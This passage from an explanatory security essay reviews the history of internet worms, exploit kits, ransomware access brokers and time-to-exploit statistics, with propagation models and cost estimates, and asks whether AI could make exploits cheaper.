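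Network telescopes count probes, so they cannot show how many extra break-ins faster scanning has caused. Worms had also been finding victims by random scanning for years before ZMap. Since 2013, though, attackers have been able to find nearly every exposed IPv4 machine within hours, and they have still not exploited most disclosed flaws. This fits the view that they were limited by a shortage of exploits worth using, or of ways to profit from them. If AI makes exploits easy to develop, attackers will already be able to find the machines.

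### Warning the owners

Defenders can use the same lists to warn the owners of vulnerable machines. Shadowserver, the honeypot operator, also scans the internet every day and sends network owners free reports about their vulnerable machines. GreyNoise, a security firm that sells data about scanners, put 24 new sensors online and concluded that benign scanners often discover and report vulnerable systems before attackers find them. These reports help only if the owners act on them.

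Heartbleed provided a test of whether owners patch their machines when notified. Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues looked up email contacts for the networks that still had vulnerable servers and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April 2014 and the second on 7 May. They counted a contact as having begun to patch once at least one of its listed machines was fixed.

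| | First group (warned 28 April) | Second group (not yet warned) |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun patching after 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun patching after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the warning had raised the share that had begun patching by 12.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 47 percent. The second group caught up once it received its own warning, and both levelled off at around 57 percent. Because everyone eventually got an email, the experiment shows that warnings speed up patching but cannot show how many owners would never have patched without one. The measure also set a low bar, since a company with a hundred vulnerable servers had to fix only one to be counted.

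Only 17 contacts answered a follow-up survey, but all of them had known about Heartbleed before the email arrived, so ignorance was apparently not the main obstacle. They most often explained the remaining vulnerable servers by saying that somebody else controlled them or that their own scans had missed them. The researchers sent no warnings about devices with built-in software, which made up 56 percent of the 588,686 vulnerable machines they found in late April, because administrators probably had no way to fix many of them.

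## Worms: attacks that spread by themselves

A worm breaks into a computer and uses it to break into others. An attacker with a scanner has to run the search and deliver the exploit, but a worm's author only has to release one copy, because the infected machines then do both over the victims' internet connections. The attack speeds up as it spreads, since every new infection adds another attacking machine.

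Researchers at Xerox wrote the first worms in 1982 to do useful jobs, such as posting announcements. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Claffy, 2002) reports that people gave up on such tools after realising how much damage a faulty worm could do. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris released a 99-line worm onto the internet. Six and a half hours later, someone at Harvard posted a warning that a virus might be loose. By then, copies of the worm were using up the capacity of computers across the United States and slowing them to a halt. The worm infected several thousand machines (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003, *Internet Quarantine*). People in the field now knew that the method worked, but no other worm spread nearly as far for more than twelve years.

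### The arithmetic of spreading

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of a worm with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

da/dt = K a(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The factor (1 − a) accounts for the worm's later slowdown, when many of the machines it finds are already infected.

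At the start a is close to zero, so (1 − a) is close to 1 and the equation becomes da/dt = K a. Its solution is exponential growth, a = a₀eᴷᵗ, where a₀ is the share infected at the beginning. The infected share doubles when eᴷᵗ = 2, so the doubling time is

t = ln 2 / K

Staniford and his co-authors estimated K at about 1.8 per hour from the number of probes that reached one organisation's network during the July 2001 outbreak of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers. Dividing ln 2, or 0.693, by 1.8 gives 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes.

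At that rate, a worm starting from one machine out of 359,000 needs about four and a half hours to infect the first 1 percent, but only about five more hours to go from 1 percent to 99 percent. If defenders take half a day to notice and understand the attack, it will be nearly over by then.

The equation assumes that the worm picks addresses at random, that every infected machine is equally fast, and that nobody repairs or disconnects anything during the outbreak. The last assumption becomes less realistic as people notice the attack.

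### Code Red

A security firm published details of the web server flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared in mid-July. It spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. On 19 July, a corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. At its peak it infected 2,000 a minute. It replaced some web pages with the message "Hacked by Chinese" and directed infected machines to flood the White House website with traffic. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, universal time, only because its author had programmed it to stop.

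Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had found most of the vulnerable servers by then. Zou, Gong and Towsley disagreed in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002), noting that the number of probes fell during the last five hours, which the logistic equation cannot explain. In their model, people cleaned or blocked machines during the outbreak, and the worm's own traffic clogged networks and slowed its spread. They estimated that it had infected only about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers that were online. The simple equation therefore describes the first hours of an outbreak well but predicts its final size poorly.

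The worm resumed on 1 August with K at about 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of 59 minutes. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. Moore, Shannon and Claffy checked directly by testing 10,000 randomly chosen victims of the first outbreak every day. Only 32 percent had the patch before the second outbreak, despite heavy news coverage, and the figure then rose to 64 percent. Their check is better evidence on patching, because the worm may also have slowed for other reasons, such as internet providers blocking its traffic.

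Many victims probably did not know they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, as people switched off their office computers. By 14 August, owners had patched about 60 percent of the infected machines in the United States but only 13 percent of those in China.

Moore, Shannon and Claffy cite an estimate that Code Red and a related worm cost more than $2.6 billion. That would be over $7,000 for each of the 359,000 infected machines, which seems high for a program that a restart removed from memory. The estimate presumably includes checking and patching many machines that the worm never infected, and is best treated as a rough guess.

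### Slammer

Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a worm could spread too fast for humans to respond, and proposed an international centre to track and fight worms the way health agencies track and fight diseases. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread that fast.

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that a researcher had found six months earlier and that Microsoft had already patched. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, but the true number was probably higher because a flaw in the worm hid some of its victims from their monitors.

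The worm did harm by making infected machines send out so much traffic that they overloaded their own networks. It did nothing to the machines' files. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Many network operators began to block the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

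Slammer hit many organisations at once, which is one part of systemic harm, and some essential services failed. But the failures were scattered. Moore and his co-authors thought the damage would have been far worse if the worm had carried destructive code or attacked more popular software. Slammer also had no apparent way of making money. When an attack takes almost no effort beyond the first copy, someone with no prospect of profit can still use it to disrupt banks and airlines.

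In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to respond to a worm like Code Red if every network cooperated in blocking it. To keep infections below 1 percent over 24 hours, the networks had to recognise and filter the worm's messages within two hours. If they could only block the addresses of known infected machines, they had 20 minutes. Against a worm that sent 100 times as many probes, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes. Real networks would cooperate less completely, so defenders would have less time than these limits suggest.

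### Why some worms spread faster than others

For a worm that picks addresses at random, the initial rate of spread is

K = rN / 2³²

where r is the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines it can reach, and 2³² is the number of possible IPv4 addresses. Doubling either r or N halves the doubling time.

Each machine infected with Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second, because it had to wait for replies. Slammer fit in a single message and didn't have to wait, so each infected machine averaged about 4,000 a second. Slammer had about a fifth as many machines to find, so by the formula it should have spread roughly 75 times as fast. The measured rates differ by a factor of more than 200. The formula therefore gives the right general scale but not a precise prediction, partly because 75,000 is a minimum count of Slammer's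 victims.

Published doubling times also differ because researchers calculated them in different ways. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each infected machine found seven victims a minute (the rate K), and gave the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. That is 1/K, the time one machine takes to infect one other. But new victims start infecting others at once, so the infected population doubles sooner, after ln 2 / K, or about six seconds. The same calculation probably explains why later papers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Claffy had fitted a rate of 1.6 per hour to their data, and 1/1.6 of an hour is 37.5 minutes, whereas ln 2 / 1.6 gives 26 minutes.

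| Worm | Initial rate K | Doubling time from ln 2 / K | Doubling time as published | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 23 to 26 minutes | 37 minutes | 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer (2003) | 7 per minute | About 6 seconds | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes |
| Mirai (2016) | Not published | – | 75 to 76 minutes | 64,500 in 20 hours, 600,000 at peak |

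The slowest worm in the table eventually infected the most machines. A worm's speed determines whether people have time to respond, but the total number of machines it infects depends on how many are vulnerable and how long their owners leave them that way.

But a worm's speed does affect which software is worth attacking. Before Slammer, attackers had little interest in writing a worm for a program with fewer than about 20,000 exposed copies, because random probes would rarely find one. Moore and his co-authors calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that few copies in under an hour.

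### Conficker

Conficker appeared in late 2008 and spread through home and business networks. Its creators designed it to build a botnet, a large group of hacked computers that take instructions from a central operator. Infected machines regularly checked certain internet domains for instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, took over those domains so that the machines contacted the group's servers instead.

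Nobody knows exactly how many computers Conficker infected. *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* (Computerwoche) reports that the Working Group at one point counted 4.6 million IP addresses, while *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) mentions estimates of up to 15 million at the peak. Counting addresses can overstate the total because a home computer may use several in turn, or understate it because a whole company may share one. The overcount can be large. In two weeks of August 2001, Moore, Shannon and Claffy saw two million addresses spreading the Code Red worm, but never more than 143,000 active within any ten minutes.

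The alliance kept Conficker's creators from using the botnet, as Chapman (2011) reported in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, but it failed to clean up the infected machines. More than five million remained infected in early 2011. Nearly a million still had the worm six years after the takeover of its domains, according to *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (2015). These machines kept scanning for new victims, which is why Conficker accounted for so many of the scans Durumeric and colleagues recorded in January 2014.

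Conficker infected many more computers than Slammer but apparently caused far less disruption. Its creators had automated finding vulnerable computers and breaking into them, but they still needed a way to send commands to the infected computers, and defenders could block those commands without repairing the computers themselves.

### Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. At first it got in by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that owners had never changed, without exploiting any programming mistake. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth from 1 August 2016 with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The paper gives an initial doubling time of about 75 minutes, but growth must have slowed soon afterwards, because at that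 rate Mirai would have gone from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in little more than three hours.

Antonakakis and his co-authors suggest several reasons why Mirai grew more slowly than earlier worms. The devices it infected had weak processors and slow connections, its password guesses often failed, and the servers that installed the program on each new device may have been a bottleneck.

From September 2016, Mirai's operators used the botnet to flood websites with traffic until they stopped working. The targets included the security journalist Brian Krebs, the French hosting company OVH and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack on Krebs's site exceeded 600 gigabits per second and was among the largest on record at the time.

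On 30 September, somebody published Mirai's source code, and dozens of variants followed. The botnet that attacked Dyn three weeks later ran on different control servers from the original. In late November, new variants began to exploit a flaw in home routers, which pushed the total to 600,000 infected devices and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Their developers had to add only one exploit to a program that already worked.

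The total then fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the outage, and the number of infected devices on Telefónica's Colombian network dropped by 98.5 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues suspected that some network operators had stepped in. A few companies that controlled many devices could reduce infections that millions of individual owners had not dealt with.

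### Why large worms became rarer

Several major worms spread in the early 2000s, including Blaster in 2003 and Sasser in 2004. Large outbreaks on ordinary computers then became uncommon, though Conficker and the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were exceptions. Three changes probably explain most of the decline.

The first was that firewalls came switched on. A firewall discards messages that nobody inside the network has asked for, so a worm cannot reach the flaw even on a vulnerable machine. Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default in 2004. Home routers had a similar effect.

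A firewall can stop an outbreak without protecting everyone. Zou and colleagues describe a standard epidemic model in which infected individuals recover at some rate γ. The infection grows only while

K × s > γ

where s is the share of the originally vulnerable machines that the worm can still infect. Suppose owners had cleaned Code Red off their machines after an average of one day, so that γ was 1/24 per hour. With K at 1.8, the worm would have died out if firewalls and patches had put about 98 percent of the vulnerable machines out of reach. Below this threshold the few remaining machines are fairly safe too, because the worm dies out before it finds them. Slammer was so fast that the same rate of cleaning would have required protecting 99.99 percent.

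The second change was automatic updates. During the Code Red outbreak, most owners took 16 days to patch their machines. In 2003, Moore and colleagues wrote that the trust and coordination needed for a central authority to install updates across hundreds of thousands of organisations did not exist. Software makers instead began updating their own products, without a central authority, and automatic updates became the default on home computers. They would have helped against both Code Red and Slammer, which used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed.

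Criminals also came to prefer quieter attacks. Large attacks alert defenders, as Herley noted, which is how Conficker's authors lost the use of several million machines. A worm's author also cannot easily choose the victims or control what happens next. Someone who wants to steal from a company or hold its data for ransom does better with unnoticed access, which they can keep for months or sell.

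The changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Mirai, which infected cameras and routers, offers a rough comparison. These devices lacked many of the protections that computer makers had introduced in response to earlier worms, and Antonakakis and colleagues blamed the outbreak on that lack. Criminals' preference for quiet access had not prevented it, which suggests that the technical defences mattered a great deal.

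Worm attacks rose abruptly after 2001 and stayed high for several years, until defenders largely reversed the increase by changing the default settings of widely used products. They did not first have to rid software of flaws or teach every owner to patch. Firewalls may remain useful if AI makes exploits easy to produce, because they can block attacks on undisclosed flaws. Automatic updates help only once a fix exists. Neither protects a server that must accept connections from strangers and has a flaw with no patch yet.

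### Shai-Hulud

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, a public collection of code packages that JavaScript programmers use in their own software. It steals developers' passwords and access keys and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Attackers can also use the stolen keys to get into a company's source code, cloud accounts and live systems, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), which reports findings by the security firm Sygnia.

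In August 2026, a related worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages that together had two billion installs a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). TechRadar counted more than 1,300 packages and called the worm a variant of Shai-Hulud (*New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, 2026). The install figure measures how popular the packages are, not how many machines were infected, because one company's automated systems may install the same package thousands of times. In September, the security firm Aikido found Shai-Hulud's code in four more package releases after a gap of 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). By October, Trent (2026) judged in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks had gone from novel to ordinary within the year.

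These worms show how attackers can get around the defences that stopped earlier worms. A firewall does not block a package that a developer has asked for, and an automatic update can deliver the infected version. Cleaning up is also difficult. Sygnia found that some victims had used their own infected packages internally, so a system they had just rebuilt could start the infection again. Because these worms rely mainly on stolen credentials, their return is not evidence that exploits have become cheaper.

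## Exploit kits: attacks packaged for rent

Firewalls stop many worms, but they let through the web pages that people open. In the late 2000s, criminals increasingly used exploit kits to infect home computers through the browser. A kit runs on a web server, checks which browser and add-ons each visitor has, and tries exploits for flaws in them. If one works, the kit installs malware without the visitor noticing, an attack known as a drive-by download. Kits date back at least to 2006, when MPack appeared.

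Kits let criminals split up work that a worm's author has to do alone, and pay one another for the parts.

### Who did what

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012) described how the trade worked at its height. The kit's author wrote or bought exploits and kept them up to date. Traffic sellers brought the victims, often by hacking ordinary websites to silently redirect visitors to the kit. The customer supplied the malware, such as a program that steals banking passwords, and paid both the kit's author and the traffic sellers.

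Some services handled everything except the malware, which the customer supplied. The customer paid for each batch of computers they installed it on. These services could rent a kit from its author and pay website owners for visitors. Some customers sold the infected machines to other criminals. Grier and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of visits to exploit pages led to ZeroAccess, a program that can install other people's malware.

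### What a break-in cost

Developers at first sold exploit kits much like ordinary software. Prices ranged from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, according to Virus Bulletin's *Exploit kit explosion* (2010). A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009 and later rose to $2,200.

Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, could also be rented. Grier and colleagues found prices from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, a surprisingly narrow range that they could not explain. The rent included a server with the kit installed, new exploits as the author added them, and customer support. Dunham and Hartman's *Blackhole exploit kit dominates the market* puts the price of the kit itself at about $1,500.

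Renting spread the fixed cost of exploits across many customers, who each paid a small fee. If 200 customers each paid $500 a month, for example, the kit's author would have $100,000 a month to spend on exploits that few of the customers could have afforded alone. Customers also did not have to understand the exploits.

Web traffic to attack was also cheap. One traffic service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 for every thousand visitors. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9 to 14 percent of the computers it attacked. At a rate of 10 percent, an attacker who rented the kit for a month and bought 100,000 visitors at those prices would have infected 10,000 computers for $580 to $800, or 6 to 8 cents each. The true cost was probably higher, because traffic services presumably charged more than they paid and low-quality traffic may have led to fewer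 infections, but even ten times as much would have been less than a dollar per computer.

### How far one kit reached

Grier and colleagues studied 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service found in the spring of 2012, along with malware from a public list of sites running Blackhole and Phoenix. They ran more than 10,000 malware files on isolated computers and sorted them by behaviour into 32 families, including password stealers and fake antivirus programs.

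Blackhole accounted for 29 percent of the malicious addresses. About half of the websites in the data led straight to a malware file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. Of the websites they traced to a kit, more than half led to Blackhole. Many separate criminal businesses therefore depended on exploits from one author, and a single new exploit could improve all of their attacks.

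Despite this concentration, the servers were hard for defenders to target because they kept moving. The domains that hosted exploits stayed in use for a median of only 2.5 hours, while the hacked websites that sent visitors to them had a median life of 44 days. Google's service listed only 22 percent of the exploit domains directly, typically 17 hours after they began to receive visitors.

### Few flaws, mostly old

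In *Anatomy of Exploit Kits: Preliminary Analysis of Exploit Kits as Software Artefacts*, Kotov and Massacci examined the source code of more than 30 kits and found that they used very few vulnerabilities, in fairly unsophisticated ways. The kits' main strength was helping customers avoid detection, monitor traffic and manage their exploits.

The flaws were usually old, too. Kerner's *Black Hat Digs Into Black Hole Web Exploit Toolkit* describes a 2012 talk in which a researcher said that vendors already had fixes for every flaw that Blackhole exploited. Its developers had taken publicly available demonstration code and made it reliable. New kits also reused code from older ones. Kaspersky's *Mind the Gap! Taking Advantage of Software Loopholes* reports that Phoenix, for example, contained code from two earlier kits.

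*MalwareLab* (Allodi, Kotov and Massacci) tested how long such exploits stayed useful. It ran ten leaked kits, released between 2007 and 2011, against virtual computers with Windows XP, Vista or 7. Each computer had a random mix of browsers, Flash, Java and Adobe Reader, all from the same two-year period. The most successful kit, Eleonore, infected about half of the computers with software from 2006 to 2008. Only two of the ten kits still worked against software from 2010 to 2012.

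Six of the kits performed identically, so they probably contained the same exploits under different names. Another kit, Bleeding Life, did best against software from around the time of its release and failed against anything newer. The experiment used leaked copies that nobody was updating, so it cannot show how well the kits worked for paying customers. But its results show that kits soon became less useful without updates, which helps explain why customers paid rent every month.

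A few kits had newer exploits. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author had begun buying exploits for a more expensive kit offered to fewer customers. That kit was apparently Cool, which used a Windows flaw first seen in Duqu, malware thought to be related to the Stuxnet cyberweapon. The exploit appeared in Blackhole about a week after a French researcher drew attention to its use in Cool. Krebs on Security noted that the same thing happened with a Java exploit a month later. Blackhole's customers thus got these exploits after the customers who paid more, once the exploits were no longer secret.

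### What Angler earned

By 2015 the leading kit was Angler. Biasini (2015), in *Threat Spotlight*, estimated its income for Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. Talos had obtained data from a hosting company whose servers Angler's operators were renting with stolen credit cards. One server received visits from 90,000 internet addresses in 13 hours and sent exploits to about 9,000 of them. The estimate multiplies that number by several others:

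| Quantity | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses attacked by each server in its one-day life | 9,000 | The records of one server |
| Share infected | 40% | Earlier Talos research |
| Share of infections that installed ransomware | 62% | Talos research |
| Share of victims who paid | 2.9% | Symantec and US-CERT, a government response team |
| Average ransom | $300 | Talos research |
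| Servers used in a month | 147 | Connections to the operators' monitoring server |

For one server, this gives

9,000 × 0.40 × 0.62 × 0.029 × $300 ≈ $19,400

With 147 servers, the total is $2.85 million a month, or about $34 million a year. Biasini told SC Magazine that Talos rounded this down to $30 million. The operation accounted for up to half of the Angler activity that Talos saw, so Talos doubled the figure to $60 million for the whole kit.

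An error in any of these numbers changes the result proportionally. If 1.45 percent of victims paid, the estimated income would be half as large. The server that Talos examined may also have been unusually busy, and the calculation counts a computer twice if two servers infected it. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of tens of millions of dollars, which could be off by a factor of several. It includes all the ransom money before expenses, and the kit's author may have received only part of it.

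By this estimate, only about 65 of the 9,000 computers attacked led to a payment, so the business depended on each additional attack costing very little.

Angler also had better exploits than most kits. In July 2015 it added two Flash zero-days that had become public after hackers broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Angler's activity peaked when it added them, although it used no more servers than before. Even then, more than 20 percent of the exploits it sent targeted an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2014.

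### Why kits declined

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in October 2013. Without updates, the kit soon faded, but other kits took over its customers, as Grier and colleagues had expected. In June 2016 Angler disappeared, shortly after Russian police arrested about 50 people suspected of stealing from banks. Researchers later linked the suspects' gang to Angler. This time no replacement lasted at a similar scale. Presenters at ROOTCON, a security conference in the Philippines, said in 2017 that the exploit kit market was "slowly dying".

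Their two main reasons were that people were using Internet Explorer and Flash less and that up-to-date software was hard to exploit. Kits attacked Flash most often, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016), and it accounted for almost three-quarters of the exploits that Angler sent in July 2015.

Browser makers were closing off this route. Chrome and Firefox either isolated Flash from the rest of the computer or refused to run outdated versions, and Firefox temporarily blocked Flash altogether when the Hacking Team exploits became public. Chrome dropped support for the Java add-on in 2015, and Firefox in 2017. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Browsers had also begun to update themselves, which removed many of the old flaws that kits depended on.

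New kits replaced Blackhole after the 2013 arrest, when criminals still had a huge number of vulnerable add-ons to attack. They had fewer by the time of the 2016 arrest, and the trade then shrank. This suggests that the technical changes did more lasting damage than the arrests, though criminals were also turning to other methods at the time, such as emailing ransomware to victims.

### Ransomware and the sale of access

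This division of labour continued after exploit kits declined. Ransomware developers now maintain the program that encrypts victims' files and the website where victims negotiate and pay. They provide both to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and usually keep most of the ransom. An affiliate who pays the developers with a share of the proceeds risks even less money than someone who rented Blackhole.

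Affiliates don't have to break in themselves, either, because access brokers get into many organisations and pass the access on to other groups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that 30 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an earlier compromise of this kind, up from 15 percent in 2024.

The transfer has also become much faster. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers used to advertise access on underground forums and wait for a buyer. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), they now often install the second group's malware during the original break-in. This seems to be the main reason for the faster hand-off.

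The hand-off time is measured only until the second group has access, which may be well before anyone in that group uses it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware. Defenders may therefore still have time to act, but only if they treat a minor infection as urgent.

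The figure also comes from a small share of attacks. Mandiant saw this kind of hand-off in 9 percent of its 2025 investigations, up from 4 percent in 2022. And a median can fall suddenly when a new practice becomes common. If 45 of 100 hand-offs are automatic and the rest take hours, the median is in hours. If ten more become automatic, it drops to seconds.

The 22-second figure is good evidence that criminals have automated the transfer of access, but weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't measure how fast attackers find or exploit flaws, because many of these break-ins start with malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, which can trick people into installing malware without exploiting any flaw.

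### Coruna

Exploits that only governments and their suppliers could once afford can also reach ordinary criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced an iPhone exploit kit of the same name through three groups in less than a year. The kit contained 23 exploits and worked on versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

In February 2025, Google's researchers captured parts of the kit when a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only certain iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites, which attacked iPhone users anywhere in the world and installed malware that looked for cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Coruna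 iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*, put the number of phones affected in the thousands.

Google could not establish how the kit changed hands, but suspected an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Whatever the criminals paid for the kit, somebody else had already paid to develop the exploits. The criminals needed only websites, victims and their own malware. Google noted signs that an AI model had written some of the comments in that malware's code.

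By then, the criminals could infect only phones that had gone almost two years without an update, because the kit could not attack the version of iOS that Apple had released in January 2024. For the criminals, Coruna was much like the older kits, with a small set of reliable exploits for flaws that the vendor had already fixed.

Groups may also share exploits sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second set of iPhone exploits, built on several zero-days. Multiple surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it in separate campaigns since at least November 2025.

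## How long attackers take to use a disclosed flaw

Ordinary criminals got Coruna only after Apple had fixed the flaws it used. Other attackers exploit a flaw within hours of reading about it, or before the vendor has a fix. Security firms measure these delays as the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and the first known attack that uses it. Defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to patch. An AI model that can turn a new fix into a working exploit within hours should shorten the interval.

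Most published figures for how long attackers take to use a disclosed flaw have fallen steeply since 2018, in one case from more than two years to zero. But the figures measure the time between different events, and part of the fall comes from changes in how people record attacks.

### What the main figures measure

In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy review, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and their volume rose by up to 100,000 times afterwards.

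In 2020, Allen Householder and colleagues measured how soon somebody publishes exploit code for a flaw. They found such code for only 3,164 of the 75,807 flaws they studied. The median delay was two days, but a minority of exploits appeared very late and raised the mean to 91 days. Unit 42's *state of exploit development* gives a mean of 37 days for 11,079 exploits, but counts from the release of the patch. These figures don't measure when attacks began, since many published exploits are never used in an attack.

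The figures that appear most often in the news come from three sources. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, calculates the mean delay from the release of a fix to the first known attack. *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), by the security firm Rapid7, measures how long CISA takes to add a flaw to its catalog. The Zero Day Clock, a website that several well-known security specialists have endorsed, reports the steepest fall in delay of the three.

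| Series | Interval starts | Interval ends | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitraş | First recorded attack | Disclosure | 18 zero-days | Mean of 312 days |
| Householder and colleagues | Disclosure | First public exploit code | 3,164 with public code | Median of 2 days, mean of 91 |
| Mandiant | Release of a fix | First known attack | 60 in the 2018–19 study, 138 for 2023 | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
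| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity | Median of 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest date in exploitation catalogs | 273 to 620 for each year from 2018 to 2025 | Median of 771 days in 2018, 0 in 2025 |

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell at every step in between. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and Help Net Security gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022. A later Help Net Security article on Mandiant's data says the mean had fallen to −1 day by 2024.

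### How an average delay can be negative

Mandiant counts from the day a fix becomes available. If attackers first use a flaw ten days after that, its time to exploit is 10, and if they start ten days before, it is −10. The mean combines zero-days, which are all negative, with n-days, which are zero or positive. Let z be the share of zero-days, a the average number of days by which their exploitation precedes the fix, and b the average delay for n-days. Then

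mean = (1 − z)b − za

Suppose that 60 percent of exploited flaws are zero-days, which attackers start using 20 days before the fix, and the rest are n-days, which they start using 40 days after it. The mean time from fix to exploitation is then 4 days (0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20). If the share of zero-days rises to 70 percent, the mean falls to −2 days (0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20), even though attackers still take 40 days to turn a published fix into an attack.

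The mean also falls when attackers have longer to exploit zero-days before a fix. If they had 30 days in this example instead of 20, the mean would drop from −2 to −9. The extra time might come from a slow vendor or a stealthy intruder. Measured in a similar way, the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş found would have a mean time to exploit of −312 days. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers exploited most flaws a week before the fix.

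Mandiant's share of zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, has risen. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) found that they made up 58 percent of the flaws in its sample. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, the share was later 61 to 62 percent and reached 70 percent in 2023. The article points out that some of the rise may be due to companies getting better at noticing zero-days.

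The samples changed as well. Metrick and her co-authors included any flaw that attackers exploited or that received a CVE identifier between the start of 2018 and September 2019. Two of these flaws had identifiers from 2010 and 2012, but the first known attacks on them came in 2019. A flaw fixed in 2010 and first attacked in 2019 adds about 50 days to the mean of a sample of 60. Mandiant may have left such extreme values out of its average of 63 days. Such values could not occur in the 2023 sample, because Mandiant analysed only flaws disclosed that year.

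Comparing n-days alone avoids the problem of the mix, and the two studies' figures for them are similar. In 2018 and 2019, attackers exploited 29 percent of the n-days within a week of the fix and 64 percent within a month (12 and 27 percent of all the flaws). For 2023, CPO Magazine reports 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. The samples are small, about 25 n-days in the first and 41 in the second, so the comparison could miss a modest change. But it gives no sign that attackers had become quicker at exploiting flaws after a fix, even though the overall mean had fallen from 63 days to 5.

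Long delays became rarer. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the flaws went more than six months before the first known attack, but only two of the 2023 n-days did. However, Mandiant published those results in October 2024, when some of the flaws had been public for less than a year.

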